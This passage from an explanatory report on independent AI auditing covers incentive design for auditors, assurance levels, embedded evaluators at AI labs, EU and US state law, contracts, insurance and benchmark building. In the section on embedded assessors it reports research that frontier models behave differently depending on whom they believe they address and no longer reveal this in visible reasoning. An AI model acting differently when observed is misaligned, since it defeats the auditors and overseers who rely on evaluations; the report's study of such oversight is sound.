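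- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms were auditing plants under both systems at the same time, and these firms made fewer false reports under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from incentives changing the auditors' behaviour rather than from the new system attracting more honest firms.

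Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so an accurate report could hurt those plants most.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four features contributed, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still sell a false report. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

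How well the approach would work for AI depends on what the auditor measures. The colleges could check an auditor because they sampled the same pollutants in the same place with the same methods. A second laboratory with the same version of Larkfield's tool could likewise repeat the career-break test, but it would find it harder to repeat an auditor's judgement that a company takes safety seriously. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas a bad report on a voluntary certificate hurts Larkfield only if its customers hear about it.

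### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they left the market in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met the safety rules. By November 2013 more than 16,000 women had had them removed, according to Medical Xpress (2013), although health officials in several countries did not think the implants were toxic or likely to increase the risk of breast cancer.

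Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court had rejected that defence in 2013. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court reasoned that only one gel was authorised for medical use, so TÜV could easily have checked for it, and that TÜV never made an unannounced visit to any PIP site. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015.

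In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (Mezher, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, 2017). They could still be liable to patients for culpable failures (Simmons & Simmons, *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, 2017). German courts dismissed the claims against TÜV in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). French appeal courts disagreed with one another in 2021, when Versailles sided with TÜV and Paris found it negligent. The French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

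TÜV may have done everything the law generally required. If so, a notified body chosen at random and paid from a central fund could also have missed the silicone, because it would have inspected the same process by appointment. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud more easily than PIP did. Larkfield could give its assessor a careful, expensive version of the tool and sell hospitals a cheaper one. The assessor could catch this by opening an account as an ordinary customer, running the same CVs through both versions and comparing the rankings.

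### Five ways to supervise assessors

The most established remedy is accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for management-system certifiers. It applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and covers, among other things, what their auditors must know about AI. This should keep out firms that lack the expertise to assess AI. But an accredited certifier still gets its income from the companies it certifies, as Gujarat's certified auditors did. The standard also doesn't cover laboratories that test the rankings, because it applies only to management-system audits.

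On 9 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on assessing AI systems. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations (IVOs) can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, is quoted in CIO Dive calling the framework a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. The obvious weakness is that companies may choose not to ask for an assessment, whereas Illinois requires audits. OpenAI welcomed the California laws but would prefer a federal requirement.

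Compulsory audits would not be enough either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and would cover tools like Larkfield's. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

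*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a third proposal, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would be a non-profit that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Inspections would make lenient audits riskier for the auditor. But the American reform left companies paying their own auditors, and lawmakers did not require companies to rotate auditors, even though three former heads of the securities regulator supported the idea. Brundage and colleagues accept that oversight is not enough and want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have relevant experience and an interest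 in a larger market for audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so Larkfield could no longer look for a lenient one. But the fees would be voluntary, and a company that expects a bad report has a strong reason to stay out unless customers or insurers insist that it join. The proposal also warns of growing partisan influence over federal agencies, and that influence could also reach a clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

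The British government has concentrated on growing the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous prime minister, counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of the current market. More of them would ease the shortage of experts and make it harder for one client to dominate an auditor's income. But clients would also have more chances to shop around for a lenient auditor, so growth without rules on disclosure or on how auditors are assigned could make certificates less reliable.

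### AI Assurance Levels

An honest, independent auditor may still see too little to justify a confident conclusion. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report on "frontier" AI state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know what the auditor checked and what it took on trust. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

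| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of querying several versions of a system, plus some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access to parts of the system's internals, company records and staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
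| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

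The estimates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and that of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Suppose an auditor spends three weeks trying to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, and fails. At AAL-1, the auditor can report that result for that system. The company may also have a more capable model with fewer safeguards that only its staff use, and the auditor might never hear of it. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the tested model is the one on sale, and ask staff whether they followed the release procedure. That would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked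 results, but probably not a carefully hidden training run. At AAL-3, the auditor would look for such runs in records of computing power, and at AAL-4 would also check the hardware in case someone had falsified the records.

Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error". For example, a company can protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal, and a thief can then run the model without any of the safeguards. The levels therefore apply to companies as well as products. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when an important assumption stops being true.

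The auditor also has to be more independent at higher levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds accreditation, a waiting period for people who move between auditor and company, and limits on how much an auditor depends on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That cap would be difficult to meet in this field, because an auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its income from each. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

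The scheme lets readers quickly see how much confidence an audit can support, but they may also mistake a higher level for a better result, even though an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Companies had also pledged, in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company's first embedded team comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

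Anthropic offers its assessors more generous terms than OpenAI does. It gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. At OpenAI, each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

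| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can reveal that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

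OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same criticism but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. The limits were causing problems by early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Apollo could at least disclose the problem because it had negotiated the right to do so.

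Requests for delay are harder to judge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy, since the public gains nothing by waiting.

Anthropic gave METR good access for METR's first report from inside the company, but redacted the report heavily. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic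 in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

METR had worked under worse terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. They had based the review solely on a report that Anthropic wrote, so there was presumably less that Anthropic would want to redact. In the later review, better access left METR better informed but made its report harder for outsiders to check. METR's eleven weeks of interviews and internal data come closest to AAL-2, but readers who cannot see that evidence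 have to trust METR, much as METR had to trust Anthropic's report in the earlier review.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the work, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But an assessor can depend on a company for more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and they are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies".

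Working inside the company could strengthen those ties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares the worry. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and auditors who interview developers every week are likely to get to know them. Rotating the evaluators would help, though the shortage of experts makes that difficult.

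An embedded assessor may also see better behaviour than the public gets, even if the company hides nothing. Krywko reports research by Transluce in which frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to. The average effect was small, but models tended to be more cautious with people they took for employees of an AI lab. Newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user. Chiodo would sample models when they do not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not let assessors anticipate new problems.

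Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank supervisor has the state's authority, and the bank cannot remove one for being critical. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

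## Enforcing standards through law, contracts and insurance

An AI assessor who finds a serious fault usually needs someone more powerful, such as a regulator, customer or insurer, to act on it. These parties notice different breaches and can impose very different penalties.

### How the AI Act gives standards legal force

EN 18286 is still voluntary. Larkfield may design its own quality management system, but it then has to convince the authorities that the system satisfies Article 17 of the AI Act. If it follows the standard, its system has a presumption of conformity, and the authorities have to show otherwise. Most companies will probably follow the standard for that reason alone.

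Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the whole Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption of conformity is therefore not a complete defence, and Larkfield could not dismiss a discrimination complaint by citing EN 18286.

A nurses' union that considers the standard too weak must persuade a national government or the European Parliament to file a formal objection, because it cannot file one itself. The Commission must also review the standard, under the same procedure, if a national authority bans a tool and the Commission finds the ban justified but traces the fault to a gap in the standard. Withdrawing the citation would end the presumption for every company that relies on it, but would not make their products illegal. The Commission may well prefer to restrict the citation to the sound clauses.

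The Commission may also write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights, and if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications also create a presumption of conformity, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which a standard does not require. The Commission would also have to write them with far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates have. Lawmakers gave the standards bodies more time instead.

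### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk duties for recruitment tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's package of amendments, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months. According to its recitals, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because both the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late.

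| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans, for example on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
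| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The case for delay is that, without standards, Larkfield would have had to guess what the Act means by an appropriate level of accuracy, and might have had to redo the work when the standard came out. But during the 16-month delay, more than 13,000 people will apply to the hospital group alone without the protection of the high-risk duties. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because some members of standards committees work for companies that would benefit from a later deadline, and they have now seen that a late standard can lead to one. The new dates are fixed, however, so the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

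Even then, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to many existing tools. A system already on the market in December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. Larkfield therefore has a reason to sell as much as possible before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns after it. If correcting the career-break fault required a significant redesign, the correction could make the tool subject to these duties.

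### Inspections and fines in the EU

Once the duties apply, the hospital group will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk tool to help choose among them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. A single rejected nurse has little evidence to offer, but the authority can demand Larkfield's documentation and data and test the tool. National equality bodies can ask the authority for the same documents, and under the 2026 amendments the authority must obtain them from Larkfield if necessary. An equality body that receives 20 similar complaints is much more likely than any one nurse to notice a pattern.

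Larkfield would answer to a national authority if it built the tool on another company's language model. If the developer of a general-purpose model sold a recruitment tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body but should find it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

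A national authority that suspects such a company can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office may take up to four months to say whether it will. It must share its preliminary findings with the company before it rules, and it can close the case if the company makes acceptable commitments, which become binding. Negotiation may fix a fault sooner than a lawsuit would, though a company can also use it to delay. The Office can respond to delay with a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual sales.

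For most breaches by providers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this concession to somewhat larger firms. If Larkfield's 200 customers pay an average of €100,000 a year, its turnover is €20 million and its maximum fine is €600,000. If a proper test for career-break bias costs €100,000, a company that cared only about fines would run it only if it thought the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above one in six. Larkfield can expect so few complaints that it could reasonably think the chance is lower.

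### Illinois's yearly audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American state law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies as large, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in that state's law.

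The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would not affect Larkfield. Its audit duty covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

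The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. This can make a voluntary standard enforceable, because the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. But it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a standard than a promise to pass a particular test every month.

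The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read the material on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

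Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports anyway, since they exempted any in its possession from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a breach from the copy the developer had redacted.

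Employees may be a better source of tips about violations. The Act protects staff with safety responsibilities who report violations, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough (AAL-2) audit to cost about the same amount, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. Damage to its reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent than the penalties.

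Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This is sensible advice for the companies, and a trial audit would also let them fix problems before anyone has to publish them.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut uses an incentive rather than a penalty to encourage independent verification of AI models. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 and approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), which AI companies may ask to verify their models. If someone later sues a company with a verified model for personal injury or property damage, the company can use the verification as evidence, as long as the harm falls within the approved scope. It loses this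 benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction.

The benefit is fairly narrow. The verification creates no presumption in the company's favour when the state takes enforcement action, and courts may not admit it as evidence in such cases. It also would not help Larkfield if a nurse sued for discrimination, because that is not a claim for injury or property damage.

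Under Connecticut's law, each IVO applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, metrics and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigned for the pilot, describes the framework as one in which the state sets safety goals and experts check whether products meet them, but the law gives the experts more freedom than that. An IVO with easy targets could attract more customers, much as a lenient auditor does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Illinois mostly avoids this difficulty by auditing compliance with procedures, whereas Connecticut's IVOs must propose measurable outcomes.

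Connecticut's best safeguard is the department's power to suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm the IVO said it would prevent, and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. An IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or purpose. But the department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations" and evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the department may know how many companies took part, but it will probably have seen few cases of harm.

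California has a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), while Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and, if it favoured a framework, whether the state could license IVOs.

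A federal law could make such verification compulsory. Under a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, large developers would have to hire IVOs that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper. Congress had not enacted the draft or any rival bill on frontier AI by early December 2026. Illinois has prepared for a federal law and will let developers satisfy the state's Act by complying with one that the state has designated as at least equivalent, including on audits.

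### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
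- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The tech companies' accord to police their own AI development is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would join a committee to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also report that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had already committed to it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

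The accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is right. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, so the companies under assessment will help decide what the assessors check.

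The auditor and the company's own board would be the first to learn of a breach, and neither is likely to announce it. The accord sets no fine, but it could gain some legal force through Illinois's new Act, which will prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit of those risks might face a penalty for the claim, though not for skipping the audit.

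### Procurement, contracts and insurance

Companies like Larkfield, which are too small for the Illinois law to cover and unlikely to attract a regulator's attention, may have more to fear from their customers and insurers.

| Lever | Who is likely to notice a breach | What it can cost the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement requirement | The buyer, before it signs | The sale |
| Contract term | The customer, if it keeps checking | Refunds, damages and the contract |
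| Insurance condition | The insurer, often only after a claim | The insurance cover |
| Liability for false claims | Employees, competitors or a regulator | Damages, fines or a settlement |

A buyer has the most influence before it signs. The hospital group could refuse to consider any tool that lacks a certificate or has not passed the career-break test. If it is a public body in the EU, it must accept equivalent certificates from other assessors. This stops it from favouring one certification scheme but requires its staff to judge which certificates are equivalent. Larkfield may offer only standard terms to a single clinic that wants the same assurances. Small buyers could avoid this by purchasing jointly.

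After the sale, the contract determines whether a failed check has consequences. A useful contract would require Larkfield to pass the career-break test after every major update, report a suspended certificate within five working days and let the hospital group run its own tests. It would also let the group cancel and get a refund if the tool failed. If all 200 customers had that right and half of them used it, Larkfield would lose €10 million a year, far more than the maximum fine under the AI Act.

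Limits on liability can undo much of this. Software suppliers often cap damages at one year's fees, which would be €100,000 for an average customer. If 300 nurses each won €5,000 from the hospital group, the group would pay €1.5 million and recover only a fifteenth of it from Larkfield. The group should therefore negotiate a higher cap for discrimination claims, even at a higher price.

An insurer can require a certificate as a condition of cover, or charge less to companies that have one. The discount may be too small to change what companies do. Suppose Larkfield has a 2% chance each year of causing a €1.5 million claim, and testing halves it. The expected saving to the insurer is €15,000 a year, so no sensible insurer would offer a discount that paid for a €100,000 test. Refusing to insure companies without a certificate would give them a stronger reason to get one, particularly if their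 customers insist on insured suppliers. American insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies with standard wording that Verisk, an insurance data company, introduced in January 2026. This makes specialised cover more valuable, so companies have more reason to meet any standard that an insurer requires for it.

Insurers tend to discover false statements late. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on a manufacturer, the insurer Travelers found that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login safeguard, and asked an American court to cancel its cyber policy. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy, a severe penalty that came too late to prevent the attack. Insurers also have little reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most €5 million, the insurer loses no more in a billion-dollar disaster, the kind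 the Illinois law is about, than in a €5 million one.

Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a standard to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements, and the former employee who had sued received $2.61 million of it. Insiders know things that an auditor's sample will miss, so rewards of this size are probably one of the better ways to expose false certificates.

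Certifiers can make false claims too. TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites, told consumers that it rechecked certified sites every year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per missed check, which may well have been less than the checks would have cost.

### From a failed check to a recall

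Suppose Larkfield's tool fails the career-break test in a laboratory. Several things then have to happen before nurses are any better off, and the process can stall at each of them:

| Step | Who acts | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the failure | The laboratory | Its client may be Larkfield, which can dispute the result or try another laboratory |
| Correcting the fault | Larkfield | It may deny that the tool breaks any rule, or fix only the tested case |
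| Suspending the certificate | The certification body | It may hesitate to offend a paying client |
| Withdrawing the certificate | The certification body | Larkfield can appeal, or carry on without a certificate |
| Withdrawing the tool from the market | Larkfield or a market surveillance authority | Larkfield may go to court, and other countries may object to a national ban |
| Recalling the tool | Larkfield or a market surveillance authority | Customers may depend on it, or have copies that nobody can disable |

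The AI Act requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules. Larkfield makes that judgement about its own product, at least until an authority steps in, and it might argue that failing a voluntary test proves nothing about whether the product complies with the law.

Larkfield might also keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which does not cover the rankings, after the failed test. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must suspend a certificate if the management system fails persistently or seriously, or if the company refuses a required audit. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by then, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Larkfield can keep selling the tool throughout, because the law does not require the certificate. Notified bodies have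 more power, because a provider of biometric systems that loses its Annex VII certificate also loses its legal basis for selling the product.

If a market surveillance authority evaluates the tool and finds a breach, it can order Larkfield to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall removes or disables the copies that customers already have. If Larkfield does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the other member states. They and the Commission have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the ban was justified. The evaluation may take longer than any of these later steps, since the Act sets no time limit for it.

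Recalling software can be easier than recalling cars. If the tool runs on Larkfield's servers, the company can disable it for all 200 customers in an afternoon. A developer that has let people download its model cannot do this, because the copies keep working on other people's computers.

Even a perfect recall does not undo past decisions. The hospital group could run a corrected tool on last year's 10,000 applications and invite the nurses it had wrongly rejected, but only if it still had their CVs. Employers often delete CVs after several months to comply with data-protection law, so by the end of a slow investigation nobody may be able to identify the nurses. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to preserve relevant data. A national authority investigating Larkfield should secure the hospital group's records before arguing about the standard.

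## Building and running a recurring benchmark

Refunds, fines and recalls deal with one faulty product at a time. To find out whether CV-screening tools in general are improving, somebody has to test many of them repeatedly and keep the results comparable. Suppose a group of hospitals decides to test Larkfield's tool and 19 rivals every six months.

The hospitals could start from two recent guides to testing language models automatically. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. That July, nine countries and the EU built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for evaluators who use existing tests, but most of its advice also helps people building one. Both guides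 are voluntary, and NIST had not listed a final version of AI 800-2 by early December.

### From a quality to a set of tasks

The hospitals must first define what they want to measure, because "good at ranking nurses" could mean several things. In the network's own hiring example, one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about keeping out underqualified ones. The hospitals choose the miss rate, which they define as the share of nurses worth interviewing whom a tool ranks outside the top 2,000. Before any testing, they write down this definition and what it leaves out, such as how well the tools rank doctors.

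The test cases should come from real use. The hospitals draw last year's applications at random, including those that no recruiter read, and remove the names. Three experienced recruiters then judge each application without seeing its rank. If a fifth of applicants deserve an interview, the recruiters have to read 5,000 applications to find 1,000 test cases. At two minutes per application, this takes the three of them 500 hours in total. Using only nurses whom the hospitals hired would take far less of the recruiters' time, but a screening tool had already put many of those nurses forward, so the benchmark would leave out the people whom such tools tend to reject.

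A random sample contains few members of small groups. If 5% of the nurses have taken a career break, the benchmark includes 50 of them, and a miss rate of 20% in that group would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Adding 250 more such nurses reduces the margin to about 4.5 points. Each of the 300 then counts as a sixth of a case in the overall score, so the score still reflects the normal mix of applicants.

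Scoring is simple here, since each nurse either reaches the top 2,000 or doesn't. Scoring the emails that Larkfield's booking agent writes would be harder. The hospitals would need a rubric, which describes what an answer must contain to earn each score, and somebody to apply it. Evaluators often use another language model for this because it is cheap. The network advises them to compare the model's grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who grade automatically are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a program can check much more easily whether an email gives the time of the interview than whether a nervous applicant would understand it.

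### Secret cases and fixed settings

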